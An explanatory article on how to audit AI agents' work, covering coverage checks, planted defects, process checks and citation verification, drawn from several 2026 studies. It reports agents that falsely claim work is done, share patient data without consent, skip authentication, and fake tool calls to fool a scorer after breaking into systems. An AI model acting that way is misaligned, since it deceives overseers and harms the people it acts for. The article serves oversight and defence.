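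With a standard harness, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 30.6% of the tasks in one setup and 16.7% in another. With a harness that recorded which items the agent had submitted and which search results it had seen, the rates were 69.4% and 77.8%. A third harness only prevented the agent from finishing before it reached the required number of items. Larger tasks remained unreliable with this harness because the agents still lost track and resubmitted items.

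Cai and colleagues also gave agents lists of up to 20 small jobs, such as checking a field in a data file, which is closer to the contract review. Agents completed none of these tasks with the standard harness or the one that blocked early finishes, but completed 25% to 50% with a harness that tracked the remaining jobs. In another test, Claude Code and Codex did well when asked to find 50 items, but agents in each condition succeeded in only three of nine attempts when asked to find 100. The agents knew the exact number in all these tasks, so stating it doesn't ensure that they will reach it.

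The harnesses that kept records also corrected some of the agents' actions, for example by moving an agent on to the next page of results, so the figures measure what the agent and harness achieved together. A contract review would benefit less, because a program can confirm only that a cell isn't empty, not that the finding in it is right.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using such a list. A user gave an agent a plan with ten steps, then asked for the steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned others again after they were finished. The table shows the percentage of projects in which the agent did every step it should have and nothing else.

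| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 38 | 80 | 25 |
| An accurate checklist | 55 | 80 | 32 |
| An instruction at each turn, based on the list | 84 | 88 | 68 |
| The same instruction, and a program that refused wrong steps | 98 | 95 | 98 |

The checklist helped surprisingly little. Qwen3-235B without reasoning did better, at 70%, when it had to write its own list and the harness showed it back to the model. This is some reason to have the agent fill in the table as it goes, although an agent that keeps its own list can also mark things as done when they aren't. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group, likewise found in *OptionWorld* that an agent can see information and still not act on it. In 35.5% of the failures they could examine, the key facts were still in the model's last input before the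 deadline.

Most of the failures in the procurement study were repeated steps, so the table mainly shows how well agents avoid doing too much. The program could reject a wrong step but couldn't make the agent do a missing one. Most of the remaining errors were omissions, and about half of those occurred because the program's list wrongly showed a step as blocked. A contract would also stay unread if the list wrongly showed it as done.

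Refusals also led to false reports. With the smaller model, the agent's messages made 70 of 86 refused steps look like completed work. This happened in none of 89 cases when the program notified the agent of the refusal in the same turn. A harness that rejects an incomplete row should therefore notify the agent immediately.

Some newer harnesses combine splitting the task with an external list. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives each part of the task to an agent with a fresh context and checks that work is complete before recording it as done. In one comparison, an ordinary agent returned to the same unresponsive window for more than 400 steps. The harness recorded the failure, later agents worked on what was still missing, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The developers chose this single case as an illustration.

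A user who can't modify the harness can still keep the table in a file and tell the agent to reread it after every ten contracts. Some practitioners do this, but it works only if the agent follows the instruction.

### When a short instruction is better

Writing an exact specification can take as long as doing the work. Suppose the contract instruction takes two hours to prepare, including a trial on five contracts, and a person needs 20 minutes to review one contract. Reviewing all 120 would take 40 hours, so preparing the instruction takes 5% as long. Reviewing only three would take one hour, half as long as preparing the instruction.

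A more serious objection is that the agent may fill in the cells and pay attention to nothing else. A lawyer with a vague brief might notice that contract 58 names a company that no longer exists, but an agent with five columns to fill in has little reason to mention it. An extra column for other concerns would help, but an empty cell there wouldn't show whether the agent had looked, because most contracts would have nothing to report. Adding many more columns isn't a good solution either, since models miss more requirements as the prompt gets longer.

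Strict control can also make results worse when the work depends on judgement. Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from a piece of text when to do something it planned earlier. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% when it had only the conversation and 72% when it also had a record of its plans. When a program also determined what was due and enforced the result, the score fell to 55%. The program blocked about 22 of the model's choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

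A short instruction and a strong final check are therefore better when the result is easy to test, as with a program that has good tests or a file conversion whose totals must match. They also suit work where nobody can list the units in advance, such as explaining a sudden rise in costs or drafting a speech. Much of the effort should then go into judging the result.

Whether a short instruction is enough sometimes depends on the answer. Suppose a company wants to know whether any of its 120 supplier contracts lets it leave early. If the agent finds one, a short instruction was enough, because somebody can read the clause. If the agent reports that there are none, the user needs to know that it checked all 120.

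## Comparing the report with the record of actions

An agent's report that it checked all 120 contracts is weak evidence that it did. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle long cases on behalf of patients, 233 of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. Anyone with the transcript can compare it with the report, and a program can do much of the comparison.

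### The audit in six steps

1. List the required items. For the contract review, these are the 120 contracts in contracts.csv and the five checks on each. The list should come from the user or a program, not from the agent.
2. Extract from the transcript which items the agent and its subagents opened, and how much of each they read.
3. Split the final report into claims that can be true or false separately. "I read all 120 contracts, and contract 14 has no limit on price increases" contains two.
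4. Match each claim to the action or source that would make it true.
5. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence.
6. Return the gaps to an agent as new work, and audit the result again.

Smyth and colleagues do step 2 without a model. Their program searches the results of the agent's tool calls for each file's unique lines, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces. A file's name in a folder listing doesn't count.

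This works less well for contracts written from a template. Two of them might differ only in names, dates and prices, so the program would ignore the liability clause they share. Recording which pages of each contract the reading tool returned works better here.

In step 5, a complete transcript contradicts the agent's claim to have read contract 97 if it shows that no text from the contract reached the agent. A claim that the contract has a 90-day notice period would then be unsupported, but it could still be true, perhaps because the agent copied it from last year's review.

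### Auditing the contract review

Suppose the agent fills in all 600 cells of the table and reports that it reviewed all 120 contracts. The program finds text from only 90 of them in the tool results. Coverage is 90/120, or 75%, so the agent must have skipped at least 150 of the 600 checks.

For the other 450 cells, the program searches for the quoted words in the text that reached the agent. Some cells have no quotation, because the agent wrote that the term was absent or didn't apply. The program can accept those provisionally if the agent received the whole contract. The results might look like this:

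| Finding | Cells | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the contract | 150 | Review the contract |
| The quotation isn't in the text the agent received | 30 | Repeat the check |
| "Absent" or "not applicable", but the agent read only part of the contract | 15 | Read the rest |
| "Absent" or "not applicable", and the agent read the whole contract | 25 | Check a sample |
| The quotation is in the text the agent received | 380 | Check a sample |

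The 195 cells in the first three rows go back to an agent. The remaining 405 have some evidence, so at most 67.5% of the checks are supported, even though the agent opened 75% of the contracts.

Matching quotations is easy to automate. If the claims are in the agent's own words, a model has to judge whether the evidence supports them, and it will make more mistakes. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested this kind of judgment on 2,335 claims from three fact-checking datasets. The paper's agent correctly identified the relation between claim and evidence 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that were contradicted, lacked evidence or had mixed evidence, but also 295 of the 900 supported ones.

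More than half of the claims in that test had a problem. If only 30 of 600 cells had one, a model with the same error rates would return about 27 of them along with 187 good cells. So it makes sense to match quotations first and use a model only for what is left. The test measured agreement with existing labels, so it doesn't show whether returning claims improves reports.

### Opened, read and understood

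An agent that searches a contract for "liability" may receive only one line of it, and many reading tools return only the first part of a long file. A user should therefore decide beforehand how much of a contract the agent has to read for the contract to count as read.

Even then, "read" means only that the text entered the context window. In a long run, the harness may have replaced the text with a summary before the agent filled in the row. The agent may also overlook a problem in text it received, as agents in OverclaimBench sometimes did.

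Low coverage therefore proves that work is missing, but an agent can reach high coverage without doing the work well. If it expected an audit, it could print all 120 contracts with a single command, and they would all count as read.

### Planting defects

Planted defects test whether the agent noticed problems in what it read. In the contract review, the user would copy the folder, add ten problems to the copies and count how many the agent reports.

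The problems should resemble ones the company has had before. An amendment might remove the cap on liability, or an annex might change a notice period from three months to nine. If a keyword search can find all the problems, finding them won't show that the agent read the contracts. For this reason, Smyth and colleagues spread the evidence for some of their defects over several files.

Before running any agents, the researchers also made a registry that described each defect and listed every file and line needed to identify it. A model given only those files had to report the defect, and had to stop reporting it once the researchers repaired it. If the evidence was spread across several files, the model also had to not report the defect when any of them was missing. Someone who uses an agent to review contracts can do the same, and should keep the registry where the agent can't open it.

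Afterwards, the user deletes the altered copies and removes the planted problems from the agent's findings, so that nobody complains to a supplier about a clause the supplier didn't write. An agent then has to repeat those ten checks on the original contracts, because the first agent checked the altered copies.

If the agent reports 7 of the 10 planted defects, its estimated recall, the share of existing problems that it finds, is 70%. Ten is a small number, so the estimate is rough. A standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* trials, the Wilson interval, is

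(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 7 out of 10, this gives about 40% to 89%. For 70 out of 100, it would give 60% to 78%.

Suppose the agent also found 21 genuine problems. If its recall is 70%, the contracts contain about 30 and it missed about nine, but if its recall is 40%, they contain about 53 and it missed about 32.

These estimates are valid only if the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones. If the user deletes the liability clause from ten contracts, the agent may find most of those deletions and still miss a liability cap that an amendment removed. The interval also assumes that the agent finds or misses each defect independently. If the agent skips a batch that contains several planted defects, it will miss them all, so the user should spread them across batches.

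Planted defects are a poor way to detect a few skipped contracts. If the user plants ten defects in ten randomly chosen contracts and the agent skips 30 of the 120, it has a 95% chance of skipping at least one contract with a planted defect. If it skips only three, the chance is 23%, but the transcript would show all three skipped contracts. Counting the planted defects the agent finds also doesn't measure how many false problems it reports.

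### Treating "done" as a proposal

A harness can run part of the audit before it lets the agent finish. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate desktop applications. At the start of a task, a model lists the required outcomes. Each stays pending until a verifier finds evidence for it on the screen or through a read-only check, such as looking up spreadsheet cells. When the agent declares the task done, a model that can't see the agent's plan or reasoning looks for grounds to reject the claim.

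In one task, the agent had to enter the host cities of three AI conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019, 21 cells in all. It declared the task done after filling in eight. The auditor rejected that claim, and the agent completed the other 13. A single model working without the framework left 19 cells blank. The paper describes that run inconsistently, once as stopping early and once as running out of steps, so it's unclear whether a final audit would have helped.

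On OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, the framework raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2% and that of the stronger MiniMax-M3 from 75.2% to 78.9%. However, the framework also adds planning, memory and error recovery. Agent S3, a framework that Wu and colleagues describe as having only partial verification, reached 60.2% with the same Qwen model. Wu and colleagues don't report results with only the final audit removed. Their ablation tests how a Minecraft version of the system retrieves memories.

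In a separate, more informative test, Wu and colleagues compared the verifier with one that saw only screenshots. They used 354 runs and treated the benchmark's own checks as the correct answers. The verifier accepted 81% of the completed tasks, compared with 67% for the screenshot-only verifier. But the published scores imply that a little over 70% of the tasks each verifier accepted were really complete, so the extra evidence mainly stopped the verifier from rejecting finished work.

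Wu and colleagues examined 100 cases where the two verifiers disagreed partway through a task. They judged the verifier with extra evidence correct in 63 cases and the one with screenshots correct in 31. The other six were unclear. Files and application settings often don't show on the screen, but a check of them can match out-of-date information. Among 83 failed runs, verification errors were the most common type of failure. For example, the system accepted weak evidence or didn't detect that a later action had undone earlier work.

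### Following a claim back to its evidence

To check one statement in a report, a reviewer may have to search thousands of lines of transcript for the action behind it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that makes this easier. The tool runs beside an unmodified agent and copies the transcript unchanged. A program indexes the messages, tool calls and results, and a model then groups them into steps and links them. The links record, for example, that a command used a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the report and follow the links back to the original records.

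In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added to a program library a function that finds the shortest route through a network. The first version of the function passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points in the network, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The final report mentioned one passing run, but the links showed which test covered which behaviour. In the other case, a reviewer could trace a claim about daily air pollution through a plot and some tables to the script and the original data.

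Both cases show that the tool can produce useful links, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often the links are right or whether they help reviewers find more errors. They call the graph an aid to auditing rather than a source of truth, because the model that builds it can group or link records wrongly. The graph also starts from what the agent did, so a contract the agent never opened has no record to link to. The reviewer still needs the list of 120 contracts to notice the missing ones.

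### Search agents that leave conditions unchecked

The required items can also be conditions an answer must meet. Suppose a company asks an agent to find a supplier contract that renews in March, has no cap on liability and allows early exit, and the agent chooses contract 58. It may have checked only the renewal date.

*When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this illusory completion, when an agent treats a question as answered although some conditions remain unchecked or the evidence contradicts them. A judge model kept a ledger of each run. For each candidate answer, it recorded whether the search results supported each condition, refuted it or left it open, and whether the agent affirmed the condition, denied it or didn't address it.

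Comparing the two entries shows how the agent went wrong. It may say that contract 58 allows early exit without having found such a clause, or overlook a cap on liability in text it retrieved. It may repeat searches that turn up nothing new and then answer anyway, or finish without considering early exit.

Ko and colleagues tested search agents on 215 questions with at least three independent conditions. Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent, answered 56.7% correctly, but in 52.1% of all cases at least one condition of its answer lacked supporting evidence. These cases included 19.1% in which the answer was correct. An agent can reach a correct answer by guessing or from what it learned in training, so a correct answer doesn't show that it checked every condition. *SearchAtlas* (2026) includes a simpler measure, the share of a question's conditions addressed by the searches that led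 to the answer.

The ledger appears fairly accurate, as human evaluators agreed with 93% of its verdicts on whether an answer was fully supported. Ko and colleagues also tested whether an audit improves the result by showing agents a ledger while they worked. The accuracy of a simple search agent based on gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.1% to 50.7%, and its rate of insufficiently supported answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%. Forcing the agent to keep searching reduced that rate almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3% and took about 70 turns instead of 42.

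gpt-oss-120b maintained both the ledger that this agent saw and the one used to grade its support. Some of the fall from 76.3% to 49.8% may therefore reflect the agent adapting to what that model counts as evidence. The gain in accuracy is more convincing because a different model judged it. Other agents benefited less. A smaller version of the simple agent improved by about five points on both measures but made more unsupported assertions. Tongyi DeepResearch became slightly more accurate and needed about a third as many turns, but its rate of insufficiently supported answers barely changed.

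### Whether cited sources support the claims

A research report usually cites its sources, so a checker can open each one and compare it with the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers automated this check in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). They had 14 models write reports on questions from a set of 130. A program paired each sentence with its citation, tested whether the link worked and fetched the page. A judge model then decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

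For the 11 leading proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject could easily miss the unsupported claims.

More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. People who delegate research therefore have reason to check the citations in long reports especially closely.

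The exact percentages depend heavily on the method. If a passage ended with a citation, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the agent hadn't meant to attribute to that source. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts to calibrate it.

Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is more lenient and accepts a source if it supports some key points of the sentence. But it gives zero to any factual claim that needs a citation and has none, so an agent can't do well by citing only its safest claims.

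The user can also check in the transcript whether the agent opened the page it cites or saw only a line about it in the search results. To find sources the agent should have used but didn't, the user needs a list of questions or sources the report has to cover.

### Logs that the agent cannot edit

Agents sometimes tamper with the records that an auditor would use. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation METR into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts tried out ways to alter them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

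The harness should record each call and result as it happens, in storage that the agent's tools can't reach. A copy on the same computer offers little protection if the agent has permission to edit it. The audit should use the results the tools returned, because an agent can write text that looks like a tool result.

An accurate log may still be incomplete. Kim and colleagues note that their tool's live monitoring can miss calls, so they rely on the full transcript and flag any entries the program can't interpret. Command-line agents also store their subagents' activity in different ways, and Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records before measuring coverage. An auditor who left them out would wrongly conclude that an agent had skipped contracts its subagents had read.

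## Checking that required steps were taken in order

An agent can refund the right amount to the right customer without first confirming who is asking. An outcome check tests only the end state, so it will pass this run as long as the person asking really was the customer. A process check tests whether the agent took the required steps in order.

Suppose one refund request in 200 comes from an impostor. An agent that never confirms anyone's identity will still pay the right person 99.5% of the time. A reviewer who checks only the results of 100 refunds has about a 61% chance of finding no mistake. A process check can detect the missing step in the first run.

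Confirming identity and checking that a payment went through guard against occasional problems, but consent and disclosure matter even when nothing goes wrong. If an agent sends a patient's records to a clinic without permission, it has wronged the patient even if the clinic then books the right appointment. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American banking rules. If a customer reports an error orally and the bank requires written confirmation, the bank must say so at the time and give the address for sending it. If an agent files the dispute without telling the customer this, the customer may never send the letter, yet the record is the same as if the agent had told them.

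In the contract review, the agent should read a contract's amendments before recording the cap on liability, but it can open the contracts in any order. If the company also lets the agent write to suppliers, somebody should approve each letter before the agent sends it.

### Turning a written procedure into checks

Suppose a company has this refund procedure:

> Confirm the customer's identity before paying a refund. Refunds above €200 need a supervisor's approval. Tell the customer the amount and get their agreement before paying. Do not say that the refund has gone through until you have checked its status.

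Each rule becomes a check with four parts.

| Condition | Required action | Must come before | Evidence in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any refund | Match two details from the customer with the account | The payment | The customer's message, and an account lookup with the same details |
| Refund above €200 | Get a supervisor's approval | The payment | An approval record for the same order and amount |
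| Any refund | State the amount and get the customer's agreement | The payment | Both messages, and the same amount in the payment call |
| Any refund | Check the payment's status | Telling the customer it has gone through | A lookup after the payment that returns "paid" |

For the first rule, a program finds every payment *p* and looks for an identity check *i* such that

customer(*i*) = customer(*p*) and step(*i*) < step(*p*).

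Suppose an agent must confirm a customer's identity and get approval before it pays them. It looks up the order at step 2, pays €240 at step 3 and matches the customer's details at step 5. A checklist that covers only whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity would pass this run. A check of the sequence would fail it, because the agent paid before confirming the customer's identity. A check for approval would also fail it, because the transcript contains none.

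Evidence that a step was taken has to belong to the same case as the action it supports. Approval for a €150 refund shouldn't count for one of €240. In an insurance run that Yu and colleagues describe, the agent gave the required notices for one draft of a request and then submitted a corrected draft. The judge model flagged this partly because the agent hadn't clearly connected the notices to the new version.

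As in the contract audit, the agent's own statements don't count as evidence. A program can compare amounts and step numbers, but a model or a person has to decide whether "fine, whatever" counts as agreement.

The checks should enforce only the order that the procedure requires. The supervisor can approve the refund before or after the identity check, as long as both come before the payment. Checks copied from one successful run may reject other runs that were just as good.

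Yu and colleagues record each rule on a "rule card" that cites the rule's source. When a check fails, the source shows whether the agent broke a law or departed from a company's usual workflow. One of their insurance rules requires the agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the caller may report a claim. Agents broke this rule in 47 otherwise successful runs, but it came from an institution's workflow, and the regulations Yu and colleagues cite don't prescribe that order.

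### Agents acting for patients

*BABA-Bench* applies checks like these to 47 simulated cases, based on real ones that expert patient advocates reviewed. An agent might have to get a patient a new walker, which means finding out which insurer pays, obtaining a prescription and placing the order. Whenever the agent acts, a program checks whether it has permission, whether it has confirmed the facts it is using and whether the case forbids the action. A model translates the agent's requests into operations that the program can process, but no judge model affects the grade.

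Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for 1,974 runs in total. They reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but followed all the rules in only 667 of those. In the other 254, the models acted without a necessary permission in 164 runs, took an action or sent a message without evidence in 126, and took a forbidden action in 88. Some runs had more than one kind of violation. Across all runs, 82% of the permission violations concerned the patient's consent, and the most common was sharing patient information without it.

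In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 asked him for permission to contact his primary care office and to sign a consent form for that contact. On the form, it confirmed that he had reviewed when the permission would end and how to withdraw it, although it had never asked him about either. It later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and member ID, and said that he had signed a consent for this. He had consented only to contact with the primary care office, but a check for any signed consent would have passed the booking.

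Among runs that reached every outcome, agents broke a rule in 11% of runs on light cases, 24% on standard cases and 45% on hard cases. Some of this increase is expected, because harder cases tend to need more permissions. If an agent had a 10% chance of missing each permission, it would miss a permission in 10% of cases that need one, and at least one permission in 41% of cases that need five.

When a model broke a permission rule in a case, it usually did so again in another attempt at the same case. In seven of the hard cases, agents reached every outcome in 52 runs but broke at least one rule each time, almost always because they missed the same permission. The agents may share a tendency to overlook it, or those cases may require a permission that few people would think to request. The researchers haven't tested human advocates with the same grader, so we can't tell which.

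The agents don't seem to have broken rules to save effort. Successful runs with a violation took 80 steps on average, and those without took 56. When the same model broke a rule in one run of a case but not in another, the run with the violation was six steps longer on average. Skipping a permission therefore looks different from stopping early, which was also common. Of the 1,053 runs that didn't reach every outcome, 744 ended because the agent declared the case finished while required work remained.

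Judging by outcomes alone would also favour the wrong models for some jobs. Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs, more than any other model, but broke a rule in 36% of those. GPT-5.6 Terra reached every outcome in 53.9% of its runs and broke a rule in 14% of those. Even the 667 clean runs may contain violations, because the grade excludes 134 further rules in the cases that need a judgement about the transcript.

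### Why other studies found more violations

Yu and colleagues tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. The agents achieved the right result in 582 of 840 runs, but only 116 of these also passed the process check. They therefore broke a rule in 80% of their successful runs, compared with 28% in BABA-Bench.

One reason is that any failed finding, however minor, made a run fail. Most findings also came from a judge model, and in 329 of the 466 runs with a good result and a bad process, no other part of the grader found a failure. The judge doesn't seem to have been too strict by the benchmark's own standards. An expert who reviewed 120 of the runs failed 93, while the judge failed 87, and they agreed on 106. However, the expert was a software engineer, and the researchers had used these same runs to refine the judge.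 The comparison shows that the judge applied the criteria roughly as intended, but not that the criteria interpret the law correctly.

Another of their experiments shows how much one kind of rule can affect such figures. Normally, the harness submitted a request after the customer confirmed it, and GPT-5.4 passed both checks in 25 of 120 runs. When the agent could submit requests itself, it passed in only one run, but the grader still contained rules against submitting directly, which made no sense in this version. Without the checks on how requests were submitted, the agent passed in 22 runs.

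Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a correct result reached through a violation a "corrupt success". They tested three models on airline and retail customer service and found that 27% to 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the field. In retail, excluding corrupt successes put Kimi-K2-Thinking ahead of Mistral-Large-3. Kimi-K2-Thinking's success rate fell from 61% to 27%, while Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%.

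Many of the violations Cao and colleagues counted were false statements about company policy or the customer's data rather than skipped steps. These statements made up 35% of GPT-5's errors in the airline tasks, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. GPT-5 came closer to skipping steps when it repeatedly promised an action after the customer had agreed to it and then never made the tool call.

The researchers manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They didn't manually review the runs that the judge had passed, so their review gives little evidence of how many violations the judge missed. They also found faults in the benchmark. Some tasks didn't allow for legitimate alternatives, and the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action. The agent then had no chance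 to carry out the action, but the benchmark could still record a success.

### What counted in 48 of 58 perfect runs

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) also automated writing the checks. In their tool, AgentPex, one model extracts rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and judge models then check the transcript for violations. Checking a run costs about two cents. They used AgentPex on customer-service runs that a benchmark had already scored by outcome, and it found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores.

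Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. Also, 449 of the 723 violations in the Claude runs broke a rule about message format, which prohibited writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. GPT-4.1 broke that rule 29 times and o4-mini never did.

Sharma and colleagues seem to report that the pattern occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 runs, though the wording is ambiguous. If so, only 12 runs were free of it. These must include the ten perfect-score runs without any violation, so at least 46 of the 48 flawed runs contained this formal violation. The number that also contained a more serious violation could be far lower than 48, but the paper doesn't give it.

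Other violations depended on a model's prediction of what the agent should do. In one run, the agent cancelled two of a customer's seven flight reservations as requested. AgentPex flagged the run because the agent hadn't looked the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations. Looking them up is a sensible precaution, since a tool call can fail without returning an error, but the requirement came from a plan that AgentPex's own model had predicted for the task.

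Counting violations can also make the more dangerous agent look better. AgentPex gave o4-mini an average score of 80.6 out of 100 for following the required workflow, and Claude 59.2. But o4-mini was the only one of the three models to change accounts without the required authentication, and it did so seven times.

### Weighting a skipped step by its consequences

AgentPex does give some checks more weight than others. Each group of checks produces a score *S*ᵢ from 0 to 100 and has a weight *w*ᵢ of 3 (critical), 2 (important) or 1 (low priority). The final score is

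min(lowest critical score, Σ*w*ᵢ*S*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ).

The cap stops good scores elsewhere from hiding a critical failure. However, the groups don't closely match the harm a violation can do. Rules about the agent's messages, including their style, are in the critical group, while rules about the order of steps, such as confirming identity before changing an account, are only in the important group. In the flight example, four overly polite or subjective phrases lowered a critical score to 85, which capped the score for the whole run at 85.

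Weighting each rule separately would be better. For a step that guards against occasional harm, a reasonable weight is the chance that skipping it causes harm multiplied by the cost of that harm. If one refund request in 200 comes from an impostor and each of those costs the company €5,000 on average, skipping the identity check loses an average of €25 per refund. If one payment in 100 fails and sorting it out later costs €20, skipping the status check loses an average of 20 cents. On these made-up numbers, one missing identity check is as bad as 125 missing status checks. Breaking a rule against writing to the customer while calling a tool might cost nothing.

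This calculation doesn't suit consent or disclosures required by law, because a violation is a failure of duty even if it causes no loss. A single violation should fail the run.

It also matters whether a skipped step can still be made up. The company can look up a payment's status the next day, so it can send a missed check back to the agent. But asking for consent after sharing a patient's records doesn't undo the sharing. Someone should review each case that can't be undone, while a weekly count is enough for formatting violations. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who get an alert for every small deviation will soon ignore the alerts.

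One mistake can break several rules. If the agent pays before doing anything else, it skips the identity check, the approval and the customer's agreement. A reviewer should group these violations under that payment, or the run will look as bad as one with three separate mistakes. A comparison between agents is more informative if it reports, for each rule, how many runs the rule applied to and how many broke it, instead of a single combined score.

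### Whether enforcing the steps helps

A check that runs after the refund can't stop the payment. A harness can instead check the steps during the run, and *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. One is a guard that checks the conversation whenever the agent tries to change an account. The other, PolicyGuide, converts the company's policy into a graph of steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a separate model follows the graph to the first step the agent hasn't completed and sends the agent instructions for what to do next.

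The table shows the percentage of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent completed successfully in all four attempts.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0 | 59.6 | 19.3 |
| Guard on account changes | 58.0 | 60.5 | 20.2 |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0 | 61.4 | 61.4 |

PolicyGuide made by far the biggest difference in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the other two fields. Fixing a phone connection may involve a long series of diagnoses and instructions that never change the account, so a guard that reacts only to account changes has nothing to check. But the simpler guard was better at preventing forbidden changes in the airline tasks. With it, the agent handled all of those tasks correctly in every attempt, compared with 91.7% with PolicyGuide.

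These scores measure the final result, not whether the agent followed the procedure. Kang and colleagues also audited the telecom transcripts and found that agents complied with the workflow most when using PolicyGuide.

Giving the agent the graph wasn't enough. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on 25% of them without help, 32.5% with the graph in its own instructions, 35% with a separate model that had only the policy text, and 67.5% with the full system. In retail, putting the graph in the agent's instructions lowered the success rate from 57.5% to 35%. A company that pastes its whole procedure into the prompt may therefore get worse results.

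BABA-Bench suggests that specific directions help agents more than general ones. Agents that read a guide on when to obtain consent broke a permission rule in 29% of runs, compared with 39% of runs where they didn't read it, though the guide may not have caused the difference. When two models were given a complete safe route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome and kept every rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Few users could write such a route, because they would have to solve the case first, but a company that handles thousands of similar refunds can work out the steps once and reuse them.

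PolicyGuide also doesn't fully prevent unauthorised account changes. It blocks the first one after each customer message and explains what is missing, but if the agent ignores the explanation and immediately tries again, the change goes through. That may be acceptable for a seat change, but for the €240 refund, the payment tool itself should not run without an approval record.

### When the list of steps is wrong

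A strict gate can block correct work if its list of steps is out of date. If the company stops requiring a supervisor's approval for refunds above €200 but nobody updates the gate, those refunds will wait for an approval that supervisors no longer give. Customers then won't get their money, even when the agent has done everything correctly.

In the procurement tests by Zhang and colleagues, a model compiled the list of prerequisites from the user's plan, and the gate used that list, including the model's mistakes. The gate marks a step as blocked until the agent has completed all the step's prerequisites. If the user cancels a price negotiation but the list still requires it before the order, the agent can never place the order.

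Mistakes in the gate's list were rare in the tests. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a policy with no memory, which attempts every step the user mentions, would score 99% behind the gate. But a generator had written the test plans from templates. A real company's procedure is likely to contain exceptions that nobody wrote down, so a list compiled from it would probably have more errors.

A gate is also less useful for an agent that rarely breaks the rules. When Zhang and colleagues built one from an airline's policy, it raised a large model's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference to a smaller model that seldom violated the policy.

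Suppose a gate catches every missing identity check but also blocks 1% of valid refunds. If the agent skips the check in 5% of 1,000 refunds, the gate stops 50 bad payments and about 10 good ones. At a skip rate of 0.1%, it stops one bad payment and still blocks about 10 good ones. The gate may still be worth having if the bad payment would cost €5,000 and a person can release the good ones within an hour. A gate that enforced a formatting rule with the same error rate would only cause delays.

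Before switching the gate on, the company can estimate its error rate by running it on past refunds that staff handled correctly and counting how many it would have blocked. Once the gate is in use, it should send each blocked refund to a person, along with the rule that blocked it. Otherwise, when a mistake in the list blocks a valid refund, nobody will notice until the customer complains.

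## Grading finished work that has no answer key

An agent can read every contract, follow every required step and still write a poor report. Suppose the purchasing department asks an agent to turn its completed table into a three-page memo recommending which of the 120 supplier contracts to renegotiate first. A program can check that the memo's figures match the table, but somebody has to judge whether the recommendations are sensible and the memo leaves out nothing important.

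The department could grade the memo in three ways. It could show an expert two memos, without saying who wrote them, and ask which is better. It could give the expert a rubric (a written list of criteria) and ask which criteria the memo meets. Or it could give the same rubric to a judge model.

An expert who compares two memos may notice faults that no checklist includes. But if both memos leave out the contract with the largest liability, the memo the expert prefers will still have that omission. Grading with a rubric can catch it if the rubric has a criterion for it. A judge model makes it practical to grade every memo, but the department first has to find out whether the model grades as an expert would.

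### Blind comparison by experts

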